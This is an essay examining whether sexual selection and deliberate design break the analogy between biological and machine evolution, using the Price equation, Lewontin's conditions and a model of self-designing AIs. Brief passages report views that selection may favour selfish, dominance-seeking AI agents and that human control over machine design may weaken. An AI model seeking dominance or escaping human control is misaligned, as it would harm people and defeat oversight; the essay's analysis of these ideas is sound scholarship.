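# Do the lack of sexual selection and the use of deliberate design break the analogy between biological and machine evolution?

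## The analogy and the two objections to it

Machine evolution is the idea that machines change over generations through a process like biological evolution. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the idea to predict what AI systems will become. Critics answer that machines have nothing like sexual selection, the competition for mates that gave the peacock its tail. They also object that engineers change machines on purpose, whereas organisms vary without anyone intending it. The question is whether either difference breaks the analogy, and if so for which predictions.

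In a June 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler said that machines were a new kingdom of life and would in time become humanity's successors (the letter is now in *Canterbury Pieces*). Butler thought that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants.

Butler noticed both differences and counted neither against his analogy. He wrote that machines had advanced with "gigantic strides" while animals and plants changed slowly, and that courtship between steam engines seemed a long way off, though people would very much like to see two of them produce offspring. Two years later he changed his mind and raised the objection from design himself, in a second newspaper piece. He wrote that no animal had ever changed its limbs through its own forethought, that humans add limbs to themselves by deliberate invention, and that it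 is a mistake to treat machines as creatures in their own right.

### A present-day version

*Machine Evolution* is an essay in the magazine *Humanist Perspectives* by Justin Bullock, Christopher DiCarlo and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with the risks of AI. They define machine evolution as the process by which machines change over successive generations, and they count any tool with its own power, from cars to computers, as a machine. They then look for a machine counterpart to each of five biological processes.

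| Process | In living things | In machines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Parents pass traits to offspring | A new model keeps features of the last | Laptops and phones keep their screens and microchips |
| Reproduction | Parents produce new individuals | Factories turn out copies from a template | Mass production of a phone |
| Mutation | A DNA sequence changes | A design change brings in a new feature | Wireless headphones; Clippy, the unpopular Microsoft office assistant that later versions dropped |
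| Recombination | Organisms exchange genetic material | Designers join features of existing machines | The smart television; the keytar, half keyboard and half guitar |
| Selection | Some individuals survive and reproduce more than others | Useful or popular features persist | Touchscreens displacing keypads |

Nobody denies that machines change over successive generations, which is all the definition requires, so no difference between machines and organisms could refute the claim that machines evolve in this sense. Some of the explanations based on the table are also closer to renaming than explaining. Calling the spread of computers a successful recombination of the feature "computation" adds little to the observation that people now put computers in everything. "Mutation" also changes meaning between the second and third columns, because a design change is deliberate.

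Bullock, DiCarlo and Mckernon acknowledge this and list three differences. First, people introduce and remove changes in technology deliberately and have every incentive to do so fast, while most species evolve a moderate mutation rate that balances adaptability against the harm that most mutations do. Second, a gene carries the instructions for a protein and is also the only record of them, so a gene that drops out of the population is gone until mutation happens to recreate it. Designers can store plans, compare many of them before building any, and revive an idea that was absent from the previous generation of machines. This difference belongs with the objection from design, because it helps explain why design is so fast. Third, machines do not have sex, so they have no counterpart to sexual selection or to its stranger products, such as the antlers of the Irish elk, which weighed 40 kilograms,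 spanned 3.65 metres and may have helped to drive the species to extinction.

They still expect a stage they call technoselection, in which machines play a growing part in designing their successors and human control weakens, though they add that technoselection has not yet taken over.

One early reader found the analogy unconvincing. The reader argued that evolution is slow, blind and undirected, producing many variants that a designer would immediately reject and occasionally one that works. In machine learning, by contrast, large numbers of people deliberately push the field forward, and good ideas spread between them far faster than genes spread through a population. The reader thought organisations were slightly better candidates, because bureaucratic inertia traps them in fixed patterns and the unsuccessful ones die out. Bullock and colleagues largely agreed. They replied that they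 had not meant the comparison to be exact, and that they had chosen the term "artificial selection" because a different selective process is at work, which should lead to different expectations.

That reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the reader was talking about where new variants come from, while artificial selection concerns who picks among them. A pigeon breeder deliberately picks among birds whose differences nobody planned, whereas an engineer also plans the differences. The objection from design therefore makes two claims about engineering. The first, that people choose deliberately among variants, is equally true of breeding, but the second, that they create the variants deliberately, mostly isn't.

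The Effective Altruism Forum essay *evolution is dumb and slow right* gives a better answer. Its argument is that although learning changes a machine's code in ways that are far from random, the altered code still has effects in the world, and code whose effects help it persist becomes more common. On this argument, directed variation gives selection material to act on and does not replace it. That seems correct, but it leaves open how strong such selection is compared with the designers' efforts.

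In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects on moral grounds to talk of humans and AI "co-evolving", because the power to engineer gives people a kind of responsibility that they do not have towards true evolution. Even if this is right, a given prediction from the analogy may still hold, just as selection still acts on dogs even though breeders are responsible for them.

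### Selection, sex and chance

Natural selection occurs when a population changes because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for it are variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, which is the expected number of descendants or copies a variant leaves. In artificial selection, people decide which variants to copy or breed.

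Sexual selection is narrower. Shuker and Kvarnemo (2021), in *The definition of sexual selection*, define it by unequal success in the competition for gametes (eggs, sperm and their equivalents) to fertilise. They list six mechanisms. Before mating, an animal may find mates sooner than its rivals, outlast them, fight them off or attract the other sex. After mating, gametes may compete with each other, and there may be a second, hidden round of choice. Shuker and Kvarnemo treat sexual selection as part of natural selection in the broad sense, alongside selection for survival and fertility. Their definition does not require males and females, since yeast cells of one mating type can compete for partners of the other.

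Biologists still argue over how to define sexual selection. Janicke and Morrow (2019), in *Sexual selection*, include competition for mating partners as well as for gametes, and Shuker and Kvarnemo (2025), in *Gametes best discriminate natural and sexual selection*, defend the gamete criterion against a later paper by Janicke. Machines have neither mates nor gametes, so they have no sexual selection under either definition. Mate choice, in which one partner prefers some candidates to others, matters most for the analogy because preference is the only one of these elements that could exist without biology.

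Sex mixes the genes of two parents, whereas sexual selection favours some would-be parents over others. An older definition quoted by Shuker and Kvarnemo equates sexual selection with every departure from panmixia, the condition in which individuals mate at random. By that definition, a population in panmixia has sex but no sexual selection. Machines likewise undergo recombination, the making of a new variant from parts of two or more existing ones, without any contest for partners. The smart television, which combines a television with a computer, is an example. Bullock and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that sexual reproduction has no clear analogue among machines. They explain sex as the mixing of two individuals' genes, but their own list of counterparts already includes mixing.

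Sexual selection sorts the variants that mutation and recombination supply. According to Merlin (2010), in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation*, the biologists of the Modern Synthesis, who joined Darwin's theory to genetics in the 1930s and 1940s, recognised these as the two sources of genetic variation. A system can therefore lose sexual selection and still produce new variants.

"Random" also has two senses. It can mean that all changes are equally likely, like the faces of a fair die, or that changes arise regardless of whether they would help. Biologists often conflate the two, according to the review *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance*. Mutation is not random in the first sense. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) report that transitions (swaps between the DNA letters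 A and G, or between C and T) make up about 54 per cent of single-letter mutations in the bacterium *E. coli*. If all twelve possible swaps were equally likely, the share would be 33 per cent.

What evolutionary theory claims is blindness to benefit, and Merlin makes the claim exact by defining its opposite. A mutation is directed if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is more probable in an environment where it helps than in one where it is harmful or neutral.
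2. In the environment where it helps, it is clearly more probable than harmful or neutral mutations are.

A mutation that fails either condition is a matter of chance in the evolutionary sense, no matter how much likelier it is than other mutations. Consider a strain of *E. coli* that cannot make leucine, an amino acid it needs. When leucine runs out, the mutation rate rises specifically in the DNA that governs leucine production. According to Merlin, this happens because starvation switches those genes on, which exposes single strands of DNA that are vulnerable to mutation. Although this looks like mutation on demand, it does not satisfy the second condition, because mutations in general become likelier there, not just the one that restores leucine production.

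An engineer who adds a lens to a phone camera because buyers want better pictures meets both conditions, at least if the engineer's judgment is any good. Such variation is directed, meaning that new variants are more likely to arise because a designer expects them to help. But expectations can be wrong, and a designer with no idea what will work produces variation almost as blind as a bacterium's mutations. How far engineering departs from blind variation is therefore a matter of degree and an empirical question.

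### When a difference defeats an argument from analogy

In an argument from analogy, we observe that a familiar thing and a less familiar one share certain features, and infer that they share another. David Hume held that any difference between the two weakens the argument in proportion. If Hume were right, both objections would count against every conclusion about machines drawn from the analogy, and the only question would be how much.

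The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a more discriminating test in 1966, one of several reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). Hesse required a causal connection between the shared features and the inferred one, and she rejected analogies in which the target is known to lack an essential property of the source. A property is essential if it has close causal ties to the known similarities. Physicists, for instance, had modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable once physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

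It is hard to say what a property is essential *for*. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so it is quite reasonable to guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, even though having a third dimension is about as essential as differences get. Paul Bartha's 2010 account deals with this by starting from the inference. Bartha first spells out how the known features of the source lead to the further feature, and calls this link the prior association. In the example, it is the proof about rectangles. The proof relies on certain assumptions, which are the critical features, and ignores everything else about rectangles. The argument fails only if the target is known to lack a critical feature, which is called a critical disanalogy.

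A difference between two cases can even strengthen an inference from one to the other. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and people have used this to argue that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, and in that respect less like Antarctica, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold hinders life. Deliberate design could be a similar kind of difference. If blindness is a handicap for natural selection, removing it is no reason to expect less adaptation in machines.

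Darwin's reasoning is a useful precedent. In a letter of 1860 he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding, together with the struggle for existence and the variability of living things, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree" and so worth testing against the facts. Some scholars dispute this reading of his argument, but if it is right, he was reasoning from a case with deliberate choosers to one without them. The argument can hold despite this difference because breeding changes a flock by letting only some heritable variants reproduce, whatever the breeder's reasons.

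### Four inferences from biology to machines

Bartha's procedure requires taking one conclusion at a time, and people draw at least four from the evolution of organisms to that of machines:

1. Selection builds up adaptation.
2. Change is slow and gradual.
3. Choosers can drive costly traits that harm the population.
4. Selection yields selfish, dominance-seeking agents.

The most general inference from the analogy concerns adaptation. Organisms come to fit their surroundings because heritable variants that fit better leave more descendants. Likewise, machines should come to fit whatever determines which machines people keep copying. This reasoning does not seem to depend on sexual selection or blind variation.

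Darwin believed that variants arise unguided and that adaptation accumulates slowly, through small changes. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (2024) treats these as separate claims in *Mutation*. Ronald Fisher defended the second mathematically in 1930, arguing that a small change is more likely to be beneficial than a large one. Sober thinks this argument fails as it stands, because of what Motoo Kimura later showed about a variant's chances of spreading through a whole population, and that Allen Orr's repaired version does better. The bigger problem in applying the argument to machines is that Fisher was considering blind changes. An engineer who can predict what a large change will do has much less need of small steps, so the objection from design clearly applies to gradualness.

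The Irish elk is the model for burdensome traits. In the usual account, mates prefer large antlers, so the antlers spread although they are a burden, and the species is worse off. This requires a chooser whose preference decides who reproduces, and a trait whose burden outweighs any benefit other than being chosen. Machines have no mates, so the inference from elk to machines fails unless something else, perhaps a customer or a program that scores other programs, can do the choosing.

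In the case of selfishness, the absence of natural selection is supposed to be good news. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that AIs will have no drive for dominance because natural selection did not produce them. According to the preprint *The Selfish Machine*, others regard this argument as false reassurance. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, expects selection among autonomous AI agents to favour selfish ones, while a rival view likens AI development to domestication, in which people breed for tameness. The prior association, between selection and selfishness, is harder to state than those in the other three cases, because selection has also produced sheepdogs and worker bees, and it is unclear which features of a selective process make its products selfish.

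## What the theory of natural selection requires

All four inferences begin with selection, so it helps to know what selection needs before asking what machines lack. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
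3. Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. In other words, fitness is heritable.

According to Lewontin, a population evolves as long as these conditions hold. They do not include sex or any particular mechanism of inheritance. Lewontin remarked that a population would still evolve if offspring resembled their parents because of culture rather than genes. The reason some variants do better does not matter either. If two strains of bacteria are growing in more broth than they can use, they have nothing to compete for, but the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the population.

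The list also doesn't specify a source of variation. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that the conditions hold whether variants arise by accident or from a guided search, and whether a person or a blind natural process determines which of them reproduce.

Lewontin's simplest example uses molecules instead of organisms. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced mutant molecules, one of which resisted a substance that slows copying. The mutant and the original both doubled every minute without the substance, but with it the original took 4.1 minutes and the mutant 2.0. At those rates, after 41 minutes one original molecule would have about a thousand descendants and one mutant would have well over a million.

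Lewontin reworded the conditions in 1985. In the new version, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith quotes in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, offspring need only resemble their parents in the trait at issue. This suits machines better, because a new phone can closely resemble its predecessor and still sell badly if buyers' tastes have changed.

Neither version is enough to predict how much a population will change, or even whether it will. Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that such summaries face problem cases, some of which concern heredity. Suppose that taller animals leave more offspring and that tall parents have relatively tall offspring, but that every animal grows up slightly shorter than its parents. All three conditions hold, but average height stays the same if this shortening cancels out the effect of selection.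 To see what selection contributes, one has to measure the two effects separately.

### The Price equation

George Price, who had been a chemist and a science journalist before turning to evolution, found a way to do this in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, presents the result as a statement about two groups, usually parents and offspring:

change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

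- **z** is each parent's value for some trait.
- **w** is each parent's relative fitness: the number of offspring it leaves, divided by the average number.
- **Cov(w, z)** is the selection term. This covariance is positive if parents with high values of the trait leave more offspring than others do, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the two are unrelated.
- **Δz** is the difference between a parent and its own offspring.
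- **E(w × Δz)** is the transmission term. It is the average of those differences, with each parent counting in proportion to the offspring it leaves. Changes to a line that leaves no offspring count for nothing.

Suppose three AI models score 10, 20 and 30 on a test, and people make no copies of the lowest scorer, one copy of the middle one and two of the best. The originals have a mean score of 20. The copies score 20, 30 and 30, a mean of 26.67, which is a rise of 6.67. The equation gives the same figure. The models leave one copy each on average, so their relative fitnesses are 0, 1 and 2. The covariance of fitness and score is the mean of their products, (0 × 10 + 1 × 20 + 2 × 30) ÷ 3 = 26.67, minus the product of their means, 1 × 20 = 20, which leaves 6.67. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero and selection accounts for the whole rise.

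Now let the copies differ from their originals.

| Case | Copies of the models scoring 10, 20 and 30 | Average change in copying | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | 0, 1, 2 | 0 | +6.67 | 0 | +6.67 |
| Blind changes, mostly harmful | 0, 1, 2 | −1 | +6.67 | −1 | +5.67 |
| Improvement by design | 0, 1, 2 | +5 | +6.67 | +5 | +11.67 |
| Design with equal copying | 1, 1, 1 | +5 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
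| Design working against selection | 2, 1, 0 | +10 | −6.67 | +10 | +3.33 |

When designers add 5 points to every copy, the selection term does not change. Directed variation therefore leaves selection in place but changes its share of the result. Selection accounts for all of the rise when copying is exact and 57 per cent when design adds 5 points, and it would account for about 12 per cent if design added 50. When people copy all three models equally, all of the rise comes from design. The mean can rise even when people prefer the worst models, if the designers improve the copies fast enough.

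The objection from design is false if it means that selection cannot act on things people design. It could also mean that selection is only a minor cause of what those things become, which may well be true, depending on the relative sizes of the two terms.

Gardner also writes the selection term as the slope of fitness against the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the example, each extra point goes with 0.1 of an extra copy, the scores have a variance of 66.67, and the product is again 6.67. After one round of exact copying, the scores are 20, 30 and 30, and the variance has dropped to 22.22. Once every model scores 30, the variance is zero and selection can no longer change the mean. Exact copying can never take the mean above 30, the best score present at the start. Further adaptation requires a continuing supply of new variants. Any source would satisfy Lewontin's conditions,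 but the speed and reach of adaptation depend heavily on the source. Blind changes will produce a model that scores 31 now and then, along with many that score below 30, while skilled designers will produce a 31 more often.

Some critics consider the equation empty because it follows from definitions and so would hold whatever the facts were. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer saying that the way to win the next match is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information. On this view, the equation defines selection and does not predict its results. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, blames much of the controversy on applications that drop the second term to simplify the equation. Anyone who dropped that term for machines would be assuming that the objection from design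 is wrong before considering it.

This definition is limited in practice because a covariance does not establish a cause. If people copy AI models because they are cheap, and the cheap ones happen to score well on tests, the selection term for test scores will be positive even though nobody cares about the scores.

Some of the disagreement over machine evolution is also about what "natural selection" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that biologists use the phrase both for Darwin's whole cycle and for a single term in a formal model such as Price's. People who say that machines evolve by selection usually mean the cycle, in which variants arise, some spread, and the next variants build on those. Their critics mean that designers, rather than differences in copying, produce most of the improvement, which can be true even of machines that go through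 the whole cycle.

### When selection does little of the work

In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) gives three reasons. Cells copy DNA faithfully whatever it encodes, each of a parent's two versions of a gene normally has an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm, and mutations arise whether or not they are useful. A biologist who sees a population becoming better suited to its surroundings can therefore infer that selection is responsible. Nettle argues that this inference fails for culture, because people change what they pass on, and change it in consistent directions.

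Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learned from five singers in the generation before. The trait was how unpredictable a singer's songs were, and simpler songs were easier to learn and sing. In one simulation, learners favoured teachers with simple songs and reproduced what they heard without bias. In another, they picked teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the last, virtuosi with complicated songs attracted the most learners, who then simplified the songs by more than enough to cancel that advantage.

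Songs became simpler in all three simulations, and the trends look almost identical. But selection produces the trend when learners favour simple songs, plays no part when they choose at random, and works against it when they prefer virtuosi. Nettle chose the size of these effects, so the simulations show only what can happen. In some experiments, each participant learns a story or a made-up language from one predecessor and passes it on to one successor. Because everyone has exactly one successor, selection cannot act, yet features such as regular grammar still emerge.

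The same difficulty applies to machines. If each year's AI models outperform the last year's, that is not evidence that selection among models caused the improvement. To find out, one would need to know how many copies or successors each model left and how those successors differed from it. Fitness is also not guaranteed to rise. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses the Price equation to show that average fitness must rise if there is no mutation, but need not when mutation matters.

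However, what looks like design at one level can contain selection at a lower one, which supports the analogy. Suppose an engineer starts with a model that scores 20, makes three modified drafts that score 15, 20 and 25, and releases the best. If we compare only the releases, the 5-point gain belongs to the transmission term and counts as design. But the changes across the three drafts averaged zero, so at that level the whole gain came from selection. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1974 that all growth of knowledge ultimately depends on blind variation and selective retention. On that view, directed variation is the result of earlier selection, in the laboratory or in the engineer's head.

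Campbell's view is hard to apply to an engineer who calculates that a longer wing will give more lift and builds only that wing. Campbell could answer that other people learned the physics through trial and error. That may be true, but they were not testing wings. The amount of selection within design therefore varies from case to case.

Selection at the two levels can also conflict. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles crowd out normal ones within a cell, but a mould left with only abnormal particles dies. Similarly, engineers might keep the drafts that do best on an in-house test while customers abandon the resulting products.

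### More and less typical cases

If selection can account for all, part or none of a change, a yes-or-no test for Darwinian evolution leaves out most of what we want to know. Godfrey-Smith proposes a graded alternative in his 2009 book on Darwinian populations. He defines a Darwinian population as any collection of things that has the capacity to evolve by natural selection (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*). Some populations are paradigm cases and others are marginal. To compare them, he imagines a Darwinian space, a kind of graph in which each axis is a feature that affects how selection works and each population is a point.

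One axis is the fidelity of inheritance. Selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Another is how smoothly fitness changes as organisms change. On a smooth fitness landscape small steps lead uphill, whereas on a rugged one a population gets stuck on a low peak, where every small step leads down. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own qualities rather than on accident. A fourth is reproductive specialisation, which is high in animals because only eggs and sperm give rise to the next generation.

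Competition is another of these features. In *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022), John Matthewson develops Godfrey-Smith's claim that reproductive competition is a core attribute of paradigm cases. The two bacterial strains in Lewontin's example grow in unlimited broth and satisfy the three conditions without competing, so they undergo natural selection but are not a paradigm case of it.

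Boudry and Friederich apply this framework to AI. They list several marginal cases, including empires, which grow without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which spread at different rates but do not mutate. They think AI differs from typical cases most importantly because intelligent agents direct its evolution. Bacteria, dogs and AI models compare roughly as follows.

| Feature | Bacteria | Pedigree dogs | AI models |
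|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with rare errors | Accurate, with genes from two parents | Practically exact, since a model is a file |
| New variants | Blind mutation, plus genes from other bacteria | Blind mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes to code, data and training |
| What decides reproduction | Survival and growth | Mostly breeders | Mostly developers and customers |
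| Lines of descent | Mainly one parent, with some sideways transfer | Two parents | Many sources, including rival companies' ideas |
| Typical step | Small | Small | Anything from a small update to a complete redesign |

Bacteria come closest to a paradigm case, but they have no reproductive specialisation, since any cell can divide, and they exchange genes, so their ancestry doesn't form a simple branching tree. Dogs fit the paradigm case in how they inherit and vary, but not in who chooses the parents. AI models differ from it in both respects, but they do compete for limited computing power and customers. They also have something loosely like reproductive specialisation, because a developer builds the successor from stored master files, while the thousands of copies that answer users' questions leave no descendants.

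Machines differ most from organisms in how accurately they are copied. DNA copying goes wrong about once in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair then cut the error rate at least a hundredfold. The remaining errors supply the variation that selection acts on. Errors in copying a computer file are rare, and checks catch most of them, so left alone a model would hardly vary. Unless designers, or training procedures they set up, introduced new variation, selection among exact copies would soon run out of differences, as it did among the three models above once all of them scored 30.

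A population evolving without foresight cannot cross a valley between two peaks in the fitness landscape if every step into it reduces fitness, but an engineer who foresees the higher peak can accept a worse prototype for a year or skip the valley entirely. This is another reason not to expect machines to change gradually.

AI models compete much as typical Darwinian populations do, but they vary very differently. Godfrey-Smith's framework does not specify how to weigh these axes against each other, and there is no agreed way to combine them into a single degree of Darwinism. Calling AI evolution "marginally Darwinian" is therefore not very informative until someone specifies a prediction and the axis it depends on.

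### Generalised Darwinism and the objection from intention

In *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) argue that Darwin's theory applies to technology and institutions, although many social scientists have held that human intention excludes them. Their argument covers any population of varied entities that wear out, face local shortages, and can retain solutions to their problems and pass them on, which includes both firms and amoebas. To explain how such a population changes, we have to explain where new variants come from, how useful solutions persist, and why some members last longer or leave more copies than others in their environment. Hodgson and Knudsen call the first of these processes innovation and the third selection. Intention can be part of any of the three explanations, but we still need the other two.

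The argument is most convincing when designers' intentions conflict or fail. Every company that releases an AI model intends it to succeed, so that intention cannot explain why some models spread and others vanish. The argument is less convincing when one designer foresees a result and achieves it. If a firm plans a better model, builds it and moves all its customers over on the same day, the firm's plan already explains the change, even if we can also call it selection.

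Hodgson and Knudsen concede part of this. They hold that Darwinian principles are always necessary to explain such populations but never sufficient, and they accept that social institutions have no close counterpart to mutation and genetic recombination. In *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*, the economist Richard Nelson separates a narrow version of Darwinism, which looks for close counterparts to biological mechanisms, from a more flexible one, which claims only that culture changes through variation and selection of some kind. Bullock and colleagues' table of machine inheritance, mutation and recombination belongs to the narrow version. The flexible version is much easier to defend against the objection from design, but it also predicts less.

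*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases its prediction of selfish AI agents on something close to the flexible version, that selection operates on systems that compete and vary. That principle alone does not favour selfishness over tameness.

Lewontin became a sharp critic of such generalisation. In *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), he and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued that evolutionary theories of culture copy the form of Darwin's theory without its substance. Biologists can say what a gene is, how parents transmit it and in what proportions. Theorists of culture, according to Fracchia and Lewontin, make up rules of mutation and inheritance to suit each case. People absorb culture over a lifetime from families, schools and institutions, rather than inheriting it from two parents all at once, and some of these sources have far more power than others to decide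 what everyone learns. Fracchia and Lewontin doubted that it is useful to call this history "evolution".

Lewontin was not contradicting his 1970 paper, which claimed that a population with cultural inheritance would evolve, not that human culture has the required kind of inheritance. Nettle has similar doubts. Selection requires separate individuals whose ancestors and descendants can be counted, but when two people revise a theory together over months of conversation, neither is the other's parent in the sense required. Nettle would reserve the word "Darwinian" for cases that meet this requirement and in which selection, more than biased transmission, explains the appearance of design. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, allow for intermediate cases by distinguishing three nested kinds of population model: evolutionary, selectional and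 replicative. A population can change over time without selection, and can undergo selection without its members being copies of one another. In their view, treating culture as selectional has advanced research on cultural evolution but has led it to neglect how people reconstruct what they learn.

Software escapes some of these criticisms. Each copy of an AI model has an identifiable original, and a company can count how many copies are running. But a new model may draw on its predecessor's code, a rival's published methods and text that several other models wrote. Godfrey-Smith has remarked of culture that with too many parents there are no parents at all, and the same problem arises here. Selection theory therefore applies quite literally to which models people copy and run, and much more loosely to how one generation of models gives rise to the next. Fracchia and Lewontin's challenge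 still applies in both cases. An evolutionary account is worth having only if it explains something that the designers' plans do not, such as the spread of a trait that nobody wanted.

### What sexual selection adds

Sexual selection enters the Price equation through w, because finding mates affects how many offspring an animal leaves, as do surviving and finding food. A population without mates still has a selection term as long as something else makes w depend on the trait. The lack of sexual selection therefore doesn't undermine the general inference to adaptation, though machines might lack the special kind of change that mates can cause.

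Darwin described two forms of sexual selection, in which males fight each other for females or females choose among males. *The Beginning and the End* (Vidal, 2013) quotes Darwin as saying that the loser does not die but leaves few or no offspring. Darwin added that winning often depends less on general vigour than on special weapons, so a stag without horns would have a poor chance of leaving many offspring.

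Darwin also likened mate choice to breeding. He reasoned in the *Origin of Species* that if people can quickly give bantams an elegant carriage by their own standard of beauty, female birds that choose mates by their own standard for thousands of generations might have a marked effect. Vidal makes the same comparison, citing the philosopher Michael Ruse, who likens female choice to picking the dog that best fits one's standards. Vidal then extends natural, artificial and sexual selection to universes, but labels the sexual version, in which extraterrestrials would compete to make baby universes, a fictional speculation.

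The comparison with breeding makes it plausible that a chooser need not be a potential mate. It doesn't explain where the chooser's standard comes from or whether it changes, and Darwin largely took the females' taste as given. Ronald Fisher tried to explain that taste, briefly in 1915 and more fully in 1930. If slightly longer tails help males survive and some females happen to prefer them, those females have sons with better prospects, so the preference spreads. Long-tailed males then survive better and also attract more mates. As the preference becomes common, the mating advantage can keep tails growing even after the extra length starts to reduce survival. The preference persists because females who ignore tails have short-tailed sons that few females want. Fisher thought this process, called runaway selection, would accelerate until the harm to survival stopped it.

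In 1981 the biologist Russell Lande turned Fisher's sketch into a mathematical model, which made explicit its main requirement that offspring inherit the preference and the trait together. This tends to happen when females choose, because a female who prefers long tails mates with a long-tailed male and their offspring receive genes for both. Any selection that lengthens tails then also strengthens the preference, even if the preference does nothing to help a female survive or lay more eggs.

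Let G be the genetic variance of the trait and B the genetic covariance between trait and preference. For every unit by which selection raises the average trait, the average preference rises by B/G. A longer tail is also a greater handicap, so it needs a stronger preference to offset it. Suppose each extra unit of tail length requires 0.8 units of extra preference to keep the mating advantage equal to the handicap. If B/G is 0.5, preference rises by less than this and tail length stabilizes. If B/G is 1, every increase in tail length produces more preference than is needed to offset the handicap, and both increase in a runaway process. If B is zero, the preference does not change.

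Even when B is zero, tails can grow long enough to reduce survival. A constant preference for long tails will lengthen them until the loss in survival matches the gain in mates, and they will then stay at that length. The inference about choosers and burdensome traits therefore requires only a chooser with a fixed preference and control over reproduction, whereas runaway selection requires a preference that increases along with the trait.

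Lande assumed that being choosy does not lower a female's fitness. If it does, preferences tend to decay, and Fisher's process may not maintain an exaggerated trait. Andrew Pomiankowski, Yoh Iwasa and Sean Nee showed in 1991 that such a preference can still last if mutations tend to make the male trait smaller. Selection then keeps rebuilding the trait, which keeps strengthening the preference. Here a bias in transmission, of the kind that design introduces on purpose, helps maintain mate choice.

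The handicap account, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975, explains burdensome traits differently: females prefer such a trait because the burden tests the male who carries it. Many biologists were sceptical until Alan Grafen published a mathematical version in 1990, in which the signal harms a poor-quality male more than a high-quality one. Suppose a long tail attracts enough mates for two extra offspring, but lowers survival enough that a healthy male has one fewer offspring and a sick male three fewer. Healthy males gain by growing the tail and sick males lose, so tail length becomes an honest sign of health. Critics such as Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó have since argued that waste does not keep signals honest. An honest signaller may lose very little by signalling, provided that cheating would bring no net benefit.

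Whether mate choice harms a population therefore depends on which account is correct. A female who chooses a mate by a runaway tail gains only attractive sons, while an honest signal helps her choose a healthy mate. Honest signalling does not require an inherited preference, so it could in principle occur among machines. A test would have the right structure if a capable system could pass it using few resources and an incapable one could pass only by using a ruinous amount.

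Runaway selection is harder to reproduce without mates. A pigeon fancier's taste is not carried in the pigeons' genes, so breeding more extreme birds does not, through inheritance, make the fancier want still more extreme ones. For runaway selection to occur, something other than inheritance would have to link the preference to the trait. Whether approval by users works like mate choice at all has to be tested empirically. In theory, a scoring program whose standard developers fix in advance resembles the pigeon fancier, while one that learns its standard from outputs it has already approved comes closer to Fisher's birds.

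## A mathematical model of AIs that design their successors

The Price equation can split a change that has already happened into parts, but predicting where a population will end up requires a model of how new variants arise. Biologists have good models of mutation, but these will be of little use if AI systems come to design their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In April 2026, Harris, of University College London's Institute of Neurology, proposed a model of this process in which people decide how much computing power each program's successors get.

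### From mutation to a tree of programs

The standard biological model starts from a fixed list of genotypes. Each genotype reproduces according to its fitness, and mutation turns some of its offspring into other genotypes on the list. Mutations are small and about as likely in one direction as in the reverse, so a lineage can return to its original genotype. Selection makes the fittest genotypes more common while mutation spreads the population across other genotypes, and in the long run the proportion of each genotype usually stabilizes.

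Even in this model, the fittest genotype does not always win. A fitness landscape might have two peaks, one narrow and 10 units high, the other broader and 8 units high. Most mutants of the best genotype on the narrow peak fall off it. Harris derives a formula for how fast a population on such a peak multiplies, allowing for mutation. In a two-dimensional landscape where the variance of mutation is half the squared width of the narrow peak and a sixth of the squared width of the broad one, the population on the narrow peak multiplies by 5 per generation and the one on the broad peak by 5.33. Experiments on viruses have confirmed this effect, which is called "survival of the flattest".

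Two features of this model do not suit self-designing AIs. Their changes need not be small, since an AI could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. They are also practically irreversible. There are about 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311 possible programs that fit into a terabyte of memory, so a lineage has next to no chance of arriving at the same one twice. Harris therefore replaces the list of genotypes with an infinite tree, which works as follows:

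1. The population starts as a single program, the root.
2. Each program has a fitness, which is the amount of computing power people allocate to its successors.
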